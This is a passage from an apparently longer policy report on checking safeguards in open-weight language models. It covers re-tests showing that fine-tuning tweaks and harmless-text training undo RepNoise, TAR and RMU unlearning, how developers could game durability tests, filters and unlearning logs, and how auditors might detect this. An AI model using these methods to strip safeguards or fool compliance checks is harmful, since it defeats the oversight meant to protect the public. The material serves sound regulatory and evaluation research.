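Much of the knowledge behind a cyberattack is ordinary skill that defenders also need, so a low cap on cybersecurity test scores would penalise models that are good at programming. Counting refusals doesn't solve this, because an honest request and a malicious one can have identical wording. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of encryption, which protects files but also lets criminals hold them to ransom. They removed such requests from HarmBench because they thought developers would be unlikely to block them. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but it leaves out much of what a hacker would ask for.

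Proud and Fram show how hard it is to remove one such skill without damaging related ones. They tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its ability in two other languages, Python and Bash. When they changed every layer of the network, the model often lost some of its Bash ability before they reached their target for Perl. Gentler changes to a single layer spared the other languages, but an attacker needed only eight examples to restore at least half of the lost Perl ability. If Perl is a fair guide, a limit on hacking ability would be hard to meet without making the model worse at legitimate work. Realistic exercises, such as breaking into a simulated network, at least measure whether the model can complete an attack, though a professional security tester needs the same ability.

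Sexual images of children, or of real people who have not agreed to them, are harmful in themselves, so there is no separate body of knowledge to test. A model that can draw people and nudity may be able to combine the two without having seen an example. None of the public tests described here covers this. WMDP's questions are about weapons and hacking, and HarmBench's 110 behaviours involving images test how a model responds to a picture, not whether it will make one. A refusal test could include such requests, but grading the failures would mean producing the images, which testers in many countries can't lawfully do without special permission. A rule about training data, such as keeping sexual material out of any collection that also contains pictures of children, may be easier to apply than a capability or refusal score.

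## Whether compliance can be checked

Once a regulator has chosen a score, someone has to confirm that a model meets it. Outsiders can attack open weights themselves, though even repeating an attack is harder than it sounds. To check filtering or unlearning, they depend much more on what the developer will show them.

### Two published defences, tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested two defences whose inventors had released the protected models. The first, RepNoise, turns the internal signals that harmful questions produce into something close to random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, is the tamper-resistant training that Mazeika described in his talk. Its inventors reported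 that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to stop. They varied details that many testers would consider minor.

| Detail changed | Defence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of the training examples, over five runs | RepNoise | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
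| Random seed, over five runs | TAR | Three attacks that had failed or half-succeeded each passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions in their best run, close to the undefended model |
| Standard training software instead of the inventors' own | Both | Attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise gave no visible protection |
| A slower start to the attack and a gradual slowdown later | TAR | An attack that sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
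| Harmless text instead of harmful text | Both | Much of the supposedly removed ability returned, after only 100 examples for RepNoise |
| Format of the question, with no attack at all | TAR, early version | The score rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to more than 45% |

RepNoise's inventors reported accurate figures, which fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found. But the inventors had tested the defence without shuffling the training examples, so the test produced the same result every time. A laboratory that copied the test exactly would have confirmed that result and missed that reshuffling the examples a few times could break the defence.

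TAR seems to have worked partly by making the start of an attack unstable. The first few training steps changed the weights so much that they damaged the model. Starting with smaller steps, a common remedy for unstable training, largely prevented this damage.

Averaging the results also made TAR look stronger. The inventors tested it against 28 "adversaries", but 20 of these were the same fine-tuning method on the same data with different settings. LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the model and needs little computing power, largely defeated TAR in their own tests but accounted for only two of the 28. A regulator should therefore ask for the worst result.

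Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they accept that such defences may still make attacks harder. Their findings give more reason to distrust a single test than to give up on durable safeguards.

### What a series of failed attacks can prove

When an attack succeeds, the tester can publish the method, data and random seed so that others can confirm the failure on the same weights, but failed attacks cannot prove that a safeguard holds, however many are tried.

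A simple calculation shows how little a few failures rule out. Suppose that each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate that n failures leave open is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks, all of which failed | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
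| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true success rate of attacks were 45%, five in a row would all fail about one time in twenty. Sixty straight failures are much better evidence, but they are still consistent with a success rate of about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 45 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and at $50 per try the attempts would cost $2,250. Testers of a large model may be unable to afford even 60 attacks, which would cost at least $60 million if each had the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for a single attacker.

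These figures also overstate the safeguard's strength, because they assume that the attacks are independent. Attacks that share data and software tend to fail together, so TAR's 28 adversaries count as far fewer than 28 independent attempts. Real attackers also adapt their methods rather than choosing them at random. They can work out why an attempt failed and fix it, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR's unstable start, or train for longer than the testers did. Once someone publishes a method that works, anyone who copies it can expect to succeed.

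Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Model M could likewise be certified as having withstood 60 fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps each. That claim would be honest but less reassuring than a safe's rating, because a burglar has to finish before someone arrives, while someone attacking a downloaded model has no time limit.

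### Standard test suites

Before TamperBench, researchers tested their defences in such different ways that the results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues point to four well-known defences that had no safety test in common. Their suite, TamperBench, sets the attacks, the attack data, the scoring and how much general ability an attack may destroy, and a single script can run the whole suite on a downloaded model. It also searches over many settings for each attack, which addresses much of Qi and colleagues' criticism.

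Even with the suite, someone still has to choose which score to use. Hossain and colleagues report results on StrongREJECT. When an attack raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other harm tests tended to rise too. But the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71, so a laboratory that used another test could rank some models differently.

TamperTest, the suite that multiplies safety by general ability, specifies the attack more precisely. Dahlgren and Muhamed use four sets of attack data, one learning rate and 500 steps, with 100 fixed questions from each test. For a model that gets about half the questions right, 100 questions give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to enforce Model M's invented limit of a five-point difference. With all of WMDP's roughly 1,270 biology questions, the margin would be about three points.

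The same defence also looks different in the two suites. In TamperTest, a Llama model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against simulated attacks on its internal signals, scored 0.321, slightly above an undefended Llama at 0.316. Hossain and colleagues included the same kind of defence among those that largely failed. Both results may be right, since the suites measure different things. But the gap in TamperTest is too small to mean much, and the undefended model was a newer version of Llama.

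Qi and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how far laboratories would agree. They matched the RepNoise inventors' results when they used the same software and settings and left the shuffling off, and often reached a different conclusion when they changed one of these. Laboratories that run an identical suite should therefore get similar scores, but their agreement would be weak evidence of how well a safeguard resists attacks outside the suite.

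Qi and colleagues want standardised tests but also want attackers to adapt to each defence, and these aims conflict. A fixed suite of tests is repeatable, while an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill. A rule could require the fixed suite as a minimum, then give testers time to devise a stronger attack. If they succeeded, the developer could rerun their attack to check the finding. Free tools for such testing already exist, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) introduced another set.

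### Inspecting a filter

An inspector could check the technique mandate for Model M by asking for the filter's code and threshold, a sample of the text it removed, the training logs and a list of every document before and after filtering. The inspector could then rerun the filter on part of the original collection to see whether it removes the same documents. A two-stage pipeline like the one O'Brien and colleagues built would take little compute to rerun. The sample of removed text would also show whether the filter was deleting ordinary biology.

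Finding what the filter missed takes more work. The formula for failed attacks applies here too, and the assumption of random sampling is more reasonable because documents don't change in response to inspection. In the invented collection of a billion documents, the filter left 50,000 hazardous ones behind. An inspector would have to examine about 60,000 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, the inspector would have to use another classifier to check most of them.

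All of this could show that the developer produced a clean collection, but the inspector would still have to establish that the developer trained Model M on it.

### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give the inspector a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The inspector then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

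Under the scheme, the developer calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the whole dataset before training and uses it to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing even one character of the dataset would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily train on one dataset and later invent a cleaner one that fits the same checkpoints.

Next, the inspector tests whether each checkpoint does best on the batch of documents that the developer says came immediately before it. It should, because Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. The inspector can run this test with 1% of the data. Finally, the inspector retrains a few suspicious stretches of the run and checks that the weights come out nearly the same, allowing for small differences between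 computers.

Not counting the retraining, the checks took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter model and on published models of up to 1 billion parameters. The checks detected faked checkpoints and spliced-together training runs.

Retraining a few random stretches of the run would probably also catch a developer that skipped filtering altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, the word list flagged about 8% of the documents. If a developer left that much extra text in, it would be spread through the whole run.

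A small amount of hidden text is much harder to find because the inspector can't test the model on documents nobody has disclosed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches. The smallest addition they tested was about 0.3% of the training data, while the biothreat text in the main *Deep Ignorance* attack was equal to only about 0.06% of the text used to train the models. The scheme is therefore better at catching a developer that ignored the mandate than one that let a little dangerous material through.

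The scheme also has practical limits. The inspector needs confidential access to the data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. The developer has to fix the data order in advance, so the full scheme can't be applied to models that already exist. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which the scheme doesn't cover because the model generates its own training examples as it goes.

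Cryptographers are trying to remove the need for confidential access with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to link a model to an approved dataset, but someone would still have to inspect the dataset before approving it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving an entire training run too computationally demanding for large language models. Instead, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This is in effect a performance test, and it is useful for a closed model, but anyone can run an open model and measure the same thing directly.

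### Documented unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an inspector cannot confirm unlearning from the finished weights, because a developer could have reached the same weights with or without the data in question.

Their argument rests on how training works. At each step, the training program takes a batch of b examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

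new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the b examples)

Here η is the learning rate, and a gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the weights. Because only the average matters, a different batch can produce almost the same step. A developer could search its training log for every batch that contained a forbidden document and replace it with a batch that didn't. The checkpoints would stay the same, and the log would appear to show that the model had never seen the document. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

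Large batches make forging easier. If σ² is the variance of the steps from single examples, the chance that the average step for a batch of b examples lies at least ε from the overall average is at most σ²/(bε²). As b grows, the batch averages get closer together, so a substitute batch that produces nearly the same step becomes easier to find. In experiments on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, random search found substitutes that reproduced a step to within about a millionth.

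Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle made of borrowed bricks. When a friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints another one to match and hands that over, leaving the castle unchanged. Photographs taken during construction wouldn't help the friend check, because the builder can repaint those too. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can show only that it followed a particular procedure, which an outsider must be able to inspect.

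Later work has weakened the claim about logs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone honestly repeats it. Existing forgeries produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who repeated the steps could detect them, including in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also finds limits to forging, and Choi and colleagues argue that fixing the data order in advance rules out the known attacks. But these defences require the log, so the original argument still holds for someone who has only the finished weights.

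This matters less for weapons than for privacy, the problem Thudi and colleagues addressed. A person who withdraws their medical records wants the developer to remove the influence of those particular records. A regulator worried about biological weapons wants dangerous information removed from the model and cares little which documents it came from.

A rule requiring "documented unlearning" could be easy to check and still achieve little. Unlearning usually takes far less computing than pretraining, so an inspector could repeat the whole procedure from a copy of the model saved beforehand and compare the weights. A match would be good evidence that the developer had done what it documented. But TAR and RepNoise were unusually well documented, with public models and code, and this was valuable mainly because it helped other people attack them. Qi and colleagues brought back much of what the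 two methods had supposedly removed.

Qi and colleagues' experiments with harmless text suggest a more useful check, which is to train the model on unrelated text and see whether the unlearned knowledge returns. Anyone can try this on released weights. Such training shouldn't restore knowledge the model has lost, so a recovery would be strong evidence that the unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, although a failure to recover it wouldn't prove that it was gone.

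*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also favours checking results. It considers definitions based on retraining generally impossible to audit and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. However, such a test can't guarantee durability, because Rosati and colleagues proved that two models can give identical answers but relearn at very different speeds. *zkUnlearner* (2025) checks the method, using a cryptographic proof that the developer followed an unlearning procedure. The proof is designed to resist forging. If it works at full scale, it could establish compliance without revealing the data, but it wouldn't show that the procedure was effective.

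### What outsiders can check, and when

Under any of these rules, someone has to certify the result, whether a government institute, a licensed auditor or the developer itself.

| Rule | Before release | After release | Without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Attack the final weights, if the developer provides them | Repeat the test and try new attacks | Almost everything, except scores for a comparison model that only the developer can train |
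| Technique mandate | Rerun the filter, sample the text, retrain parts of the run and repeat the unlearning | The same, if the developer has kept the data, logs and checkpoints | Very little about the method, but outsiders can test whether the knowledge remains |
| Process rule | Review the plan and the evidence behind it | Audit whether the developer followed the plan | Read the published plan and test its claims about the model |

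Outsiders could check compliance with a technique mandate much more easily if developers published their training data. EleutherAI did this for Pythia, a family of small models, and also published the exact order of the documents, which let Choi and colleagues test their methods on the models. A company worried about copyright could publish only a fingerprint of each document. Outsiders could then search the list for the fingerprints of known hazardous papers, but they would find only exact copies, because even an extra space changes the fingerprint.

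## How each kind of rule can be gamed

A released model may be easy to misuse even if an inspector confirms that its developer met a rule to the letter. If a company needs a certain score to release its model, it has a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them to control behaviour. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it more loosely, saying that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

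### How a score drifts away from the danger

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a safeguard test. The examples below are invented.

Regressional failure comes from measurement error, because picking the best score also means picking a lucky error. Suppose Model M's true score after an attack is 47%, the limit is 45%, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of two points. The model will pass about 16% of the time. If the developer tests ten equally hazardous versions and submits the one with the lowest score, its chance of passing rises to about 82%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but retesting the chosen version with new questions would remove most of the luck.

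Extremal failure happens when someone pushes a score beyond the range in which it was informative. A model that gets 30% on a four-option biology test probably knows little biology, since guessing would give 25%. If the developer then trains the score down to 10%, the model looks safer, but it can hardly do that much worse than chance unless it can identify the right answers and avoid them, or has stopped giving usable answers.

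In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a test result and safety. Careful developers may both filter their training data and train firm refusals, so models that refuse more also tend to know less. If a regulator then requires a high refusal rate, models will refuse more but know as much as before.

Adversarial failure can happen only when a second party's aims differ from the rule-maker's. For example, a developer that knows testers will attack with one public dataset can train the model to withstand attacks using that dataset and neglect attacks using others.

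The damage from gaming a test depends on the kind of error the test makes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the harmful form is more likely when the gap between measure and goal is usually small but occasionally enormous. A regulator should therefore worry more about a test that occasionally passes a safeguard that doesn't work at all than about one that is often wrong by two points, because developers who search for a model that passes may end up selecting one with an ineffective safeguard.

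### Passing by delay

A safeguard can pass a test with a fixed attack budget by postponing its failure until after the budget runs out. Suppose the regulator tests a model with 500 steps of fine-tuning and requires its hazardous biology score to stay at or below 45%. A cost curve shows what happens beyond those 500 steps by plotting the hazardous score against the attacker's effort, measured here in training steps. These invented figures trace three such curves.

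| Training steps | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 72% | 30% | 38% |
| 500 | 72% | 31% | 46% |
| 600 | 72% | 70% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 72% | 48% |

Safeguard A's curve stays flat until the test ends at 500 steps, then rises steeply. It passes easily, while Safeguard B fails by one point. But an attacker who trains for another 100 steps, at a cost of perhaps a dollar, gets far more out of the model with Safeguard A than out of the one with Safeguard B. This can happen without the developer planning it. If the developer tries many versions of a safeguard and keeps whichever does best at 500 steps, it can't tell which versions prevent an attack and which only delay it.

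Existing defences tend to fail under longer attacks. *A Few Steps Further*, a paper mostly by researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, surveys fifteen recent defences and finds that each assumes a limited attacker, though nothing enforces those limits once the model is released. Some defences protect the model against small changes to its weights. Others train the model against a short simulated attack, or try to make harmful training ruin its general ability.

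The team then built six of the defences into four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three settings, for 72 runs in total. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times, which took 3,375 steps. All 72 runs produced a model more harmful than the one the developer would have released. Scores on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 rose by an average of 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. At one of the settings on Llama 3.1, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, and the unprotected model scored 0.528.

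The results for a defence called VAA were exceptions. It kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout, but sharply lowered its general ability, from 0.664 to 0.425, before anyone attacked. On another model, Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.363 at one setting and then fall to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have little use for such a damaged model, so it seems harsh to count that run as a failure of the defence.

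"More harmful than at release" is also an easy threshold to meet, and the smallest rises may mean little because the team ran each setting only once. The timing is stronger evidence against the defences. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the unprotected model, so many of the defences added little delay. But the study measured willingness to answer harmful requests and didn't include data filtering, so it is a poor guide to how long a filtered model takes to learn what was left out.

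### Doubling the budget

Researchers studying adversarial examples, which are inputs such as images altered slightly to fool a classifier, encountered the problem of short attacks years earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the shorter attack made the defence look stronger than it was. The paper adds that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

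*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an image defence whose inventors had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 attack steps and to 10% with 250. More steps made no further difference, so the defence would then have passed the doubling check. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%. The doubling check can reveal that testers stopped an attack too soon, but a defence can still pass it if they chose the wrong attack.

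The check also works differently for open weights. Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the alteration small, and extra steps only help them search within that limit. With open weights, the attacker is limited by the amount of training itself, and enough training will undo any safeguard, so testers shouldn't expect the curve to level off for good. They can instead keep doubling the amount of training until the model exceeds the allowed score, then report how much training that took.

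A clause for Model M could set its pass mark at 10,000 steps, which Safeguard A would fail, and require the developer to publish the scores at 20,000 and 40,000 as well. A developer could still design a safeguard that fails abruptly at 41,000 steps, but attackers would need about 80 times as much training to break it as they would if it failed just past 500. Testers can save money by scoring one long run at intervals, as the Ben-Gurion team did at 21 points, but the early scores may understate what a short attack could do because long runs often begin with very gentle training.

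The 2019 paper also warns developers against testing a defence only with the attacks they used to train it. It advises against following its checklist blindly, since there are probably useless defences that satisfy every item.A regulator who turned the checklist into law would be ignoring that advice.

### What Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory

Coglianese has long questioned the enthusiasm for performance standards. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his essay in The Regulatory Review, lists four dangers: continued conflict over the standard, fraud, teaching to the test, and tunnel vision, in which firms meet one goal by sacrificing another. An example of tunnel vision is a former US requirement that medicine containers be impossible for children to open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left them open, which made poisoning more likely. Coglianese accepts that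 these problems can arise under any kind of rule but thinks performance standards may make some of them worse. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, he argues that a performance standard "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes".

In the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated, testers put the car on rollers indoors, drive it through a set pattern of speeds and measure its exhaust. One American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The patterns are public so that any laboratory can run the test fairly, but this lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise them. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software in *How They Did It* and found that it compared the time and distance driven with the profiles of known tests, up to seven in later versions. The car stayed in its clean mode until the drive no longer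 matched any profile, then cut back its emission controls. Some models released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

Routine checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for about seven years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied mainly on manufacturers to check cars already in use and tested only a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions while testing diesel cars on the road for a nonprofit group. A BMW in their study met its targets, so the standard was achievable. The EPA had encountered similar gaming before. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash) describes truck engines of the 1990s that passed the laboratory test but switched to a dirtier mode after a while on the open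 road.

A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the agency's compliance director told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet (Bunker, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, 2015). The European Union went further, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). It added a road test and surprise tests, let independent groups run their own tests, and required manufacturers to declare any strategy that changes how the emission controls behave. Diesel models that passed the road test emitted no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, whereas earlier diesels had averaged about 450 or 800, depending on the standard they were built to. The auditors still see a risk that manufacturers will design cars around the new test, which leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below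 −7°C.

It is harder to cheat on a safeguard test of an open-weight model than on a car emissions test. Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was on test rollers rather than a road, but safeguard testers change the weights with the same tools that attackers use. Everyone also downloads the same weights, so outsiders can repeat the test at any time. A developer could more easily exploit the wording of the questions, by training the model to fail them in the public test's format but answer them when they are reworded. Qi and colleagues found that an early version of one defence behaved somewhat like this, probably by accident.

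Car regulators had an easier job in some respects. They could compare laboratory results with results from ordinary driving, which was what they cared about, whereas a safeguard tester has to guess what future attackers will do. The EU could also order recalls, but a developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

Gaming a test without fraud may be a bigger worry than fraud itself. Under the EU's old laboratory test, some manufacturers lowered their carbon dioxide figures by, for example, adjusting the tyre pressure or disabling the alternator. The auditors cite estimates that the official figures for new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by 9%. A developer could similarly tune its safeguard to a 500-step test without deceiving anyone.

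### Meeting the wording of a mandate

No law yet requires developers to filter or unlearn, so any account of how they would game such a rule is a prediction. These predictions are fairly safe because filtering can make a model worse at legitimate biology, and a developer that sells to biologists would want to preserve as much of that ability as possible.

The easiest way to game the mandate is to use a weak filter. The invented mandate for Model M doesn't specify the confidence score at which the listed classifier must mark a document for deletion. If a collection has a million hazardous documents, a developer can delete only the most obvious 40%, leave 600,000 behind, and still comply in full. A developer can also weaken a filter by changing how the text is prepared. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* let through any document with fewer than two suspect terms, so cutting long papers into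 short passages before filtering would let more of their text through. Specifying an error rate would rule out such a weak classifier setting, but the developer could then tune its classifier to the documents the regulator uses to measure errors.

A developer can game a rule that requires unlearning by choosing a narrow list of topics. It might train its model to forget twenty named pathogens and document every setting, but leave intact the model's knowledge of general laboratory methods that apply to all of them. If the regulator's own test mostly covers those pathogens, the model will also score well.

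A developer could use synthetic data to get around a rule that requires filtering only before pretraining. If its model is weak at biology, the developer could buy a large set of questions and answers generated by another company's unfiltered model and train on them without breaking the rule. A rule that covers every later stage of training would also have to cover the answers the model generates during reinforcement learning.

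These tricks do less damage to safety than building a model to cheat a good durability test, but they are harder to expose. Anyone can attack published weights and find that the safeguards fail abruptly at 600 steps, but only someone with access to the developer's records can see a lenient threshold. Coglianese's suspicion of performance standards may therefore apply less to open models than to cars.

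A process rule gives the developer even more room to game the rule. If the developer already knows that its safeguard lasts for 550 steps, it can promise in its plan that the safeguard will withstand 500. The auditor would then correctly report that the developer had kept its promise.

### Remedies and their cost in predictability

Testers can keep part of the test secret. The regulator would publish the kinds of attack, the budget and the limit, but hold back the data and settings. A developer could still estimate its chances by attacking its own model in many ways, which is what the regulator wants it to do. But it would learn the result only after paying for the training, and would struggle to contest a failure it couldn't examine. If the regulator explained the failure, it would give away part of the secret. A less burdensome measure, borrowed from the European rules on emission strategies,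 is to make the developer declare which attacks it rehearsed during training, so that testers can use others. This would leave an honest developer only slightly less certain of whether its model will pass.

Replacing the test regularly keeps its attacks from becoming outdated. The EU's experience with vehicle emissions suggests putting the replacement dates into law. Its laboratory test, in use since 1990, wasn't replaced until 2017, although the European Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that emissions on the road differed greatly from those in the laboratory. Replacement is awkward for models that take months to train. If the new test applies at once, a developer may face attacks it couldn't have planned for. If the regulator lets the developer use the test that was in force when training began, the model may be released with a well-known weakness.

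Bounties pay outsiders to find what official testers miss, as the West Virginia researchers did without a bounty. They work best before release, but outsiders then need access to the weights, and one of them might leak a model that the regulator would have stopped. A bounty for each successful attack could also bring in many trivial variations of one method, so it would be better to pay for the cheapest attack that breaks the limit. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a similar story, possibly a legend, in which a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A bounty period with a closing date delays the developer somewhat but lets it know when the uncertainty will end.

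The remaining option is to punish a developer if its safeguard fails after release. A large enough fine gives the developer a reason to look beyond the official test. If cutting corners saves $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable. Cheating should be more likely to be discovered with open weights than it was with Volkswagen's cars, so smaller fines might be enough. In the United States, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, but by early 2019 no EU country had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules themselves.

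This is the hardest of the four remedies to plan for, because a developer can't know what attacks people will invent in the next two years. A careful company could be penalized for an attack nobody foresaw, and a small one might give up open release. It would be fairer to fine developers for hiding a weakness they had found or failing to run the longer attacks the rule required, and to count an unforeseen attack only against the next model. The public would still bear the risk from unforeseen attacks, since the vulnerable model would remain in circulation.

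## How well the candidate methods have held up

A rule that requires a method has to name one, and pretraining-data filtering has the best record so far, though only for some subjects and against some attacks. The main alternatives are unlearning, tamper-resistant training and self-destructing models, all of which developers can apply to a finished model. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in the best-known versions of all three, usually within about a year of publication, and none looks mature enough to require.

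### TAR's simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known form of tamper-resistant training. Its inventors first described it in August 2024, in a preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model an ordinary safeguard, then ran 750 rounds of the nested training that Mazeika outlined in his talk. Each round simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusted the model's original weights to reduce

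λ₁ × (average loss after the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary text)

The first loss is low when the attacked model is highly uncertain about the next word in a hazardous text. The second rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text or if its internal signals drift from their earlier values. For biology, the first loss had four times the weight of the second (λ₁ = 4λ₂).

The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's error, but the TAR paper found that this taught the model to make the error spike during the first few steps of an attack and left it low afterwards. Aiming for uncertainty instead kept the simulated attacker from making progress for all 64 steps.

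The preprint's abstract claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the abstract of the 2025 conference version claimed hundreds. The table compares the two versions. The biology scores are from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25% and the undefended model scored 70.5%.

| | Preprint, August 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
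| Usual length of a test attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of biology attacks | 28 | 26 |
| TAR's average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| TAR's general knowledge before attack (undefended: 67.3%) | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) also had to correct their data between the two versions. On 14 October, they announced in *tamper-resistance*, the public repository for TAR's code, that they had found contamination in one of the datasets meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They trained a new biology model and asked other researchers to use it. They didn't say in the notice how much the contamination had affected the results.

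Results varied widely around the published average, which still looks good. Of the 26 biology attacks, 18 left the score at 30% or below, and six raised it above 50%. The most successful raised it to 68%, almost the undefended model's score. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, a TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to get them, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

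Qi and colleagues had shown by December 2024 that small changes to an attack could defeat TAR. Zhang's master's-level study at MIT, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also found that the same attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others.

The loss of general ability may be a bigger problem for a mandate. Hossain and colleagues measured the released TAR model at about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. They also applied TAR themselves to three models. It lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

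### RMU and the return of unlearned knowledge

Li and colleagues introduced a leading unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with WMDP in March 2024. RMU works on the signals inside one layer of the network. It picks a random direction u and trains the model to reduce

‖signal for hazardous text − c·u‖² + α‖signal for ordinary text − original signal‖²

Here c sets the strength of the random signal, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. The first term makes the layer's output on hazardous text useless to later layers. The second keeps its output on ordinary text close to what it was. The method is much simpler than TAR because it doesn't simulate an attacker.

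The unlearning method RMU works well until someone retrains the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. RMU cut the model's WMDP biology score from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 34%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 57%.

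The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Every method that had preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples removed more than 25 points of protection.

Che and colleagues also gave each method an unlearning score, calculated before any attack:

(fall in hazardous score − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

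RMU's unlearning score is 0.84, where a perfect method would score 1. RMU reduced the hazardous score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, and the difference, 0.38, is divided by 0.45. The table shows these scores beside the results after tampering. ELM is another unlearning method, and circuit breaking is the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering.

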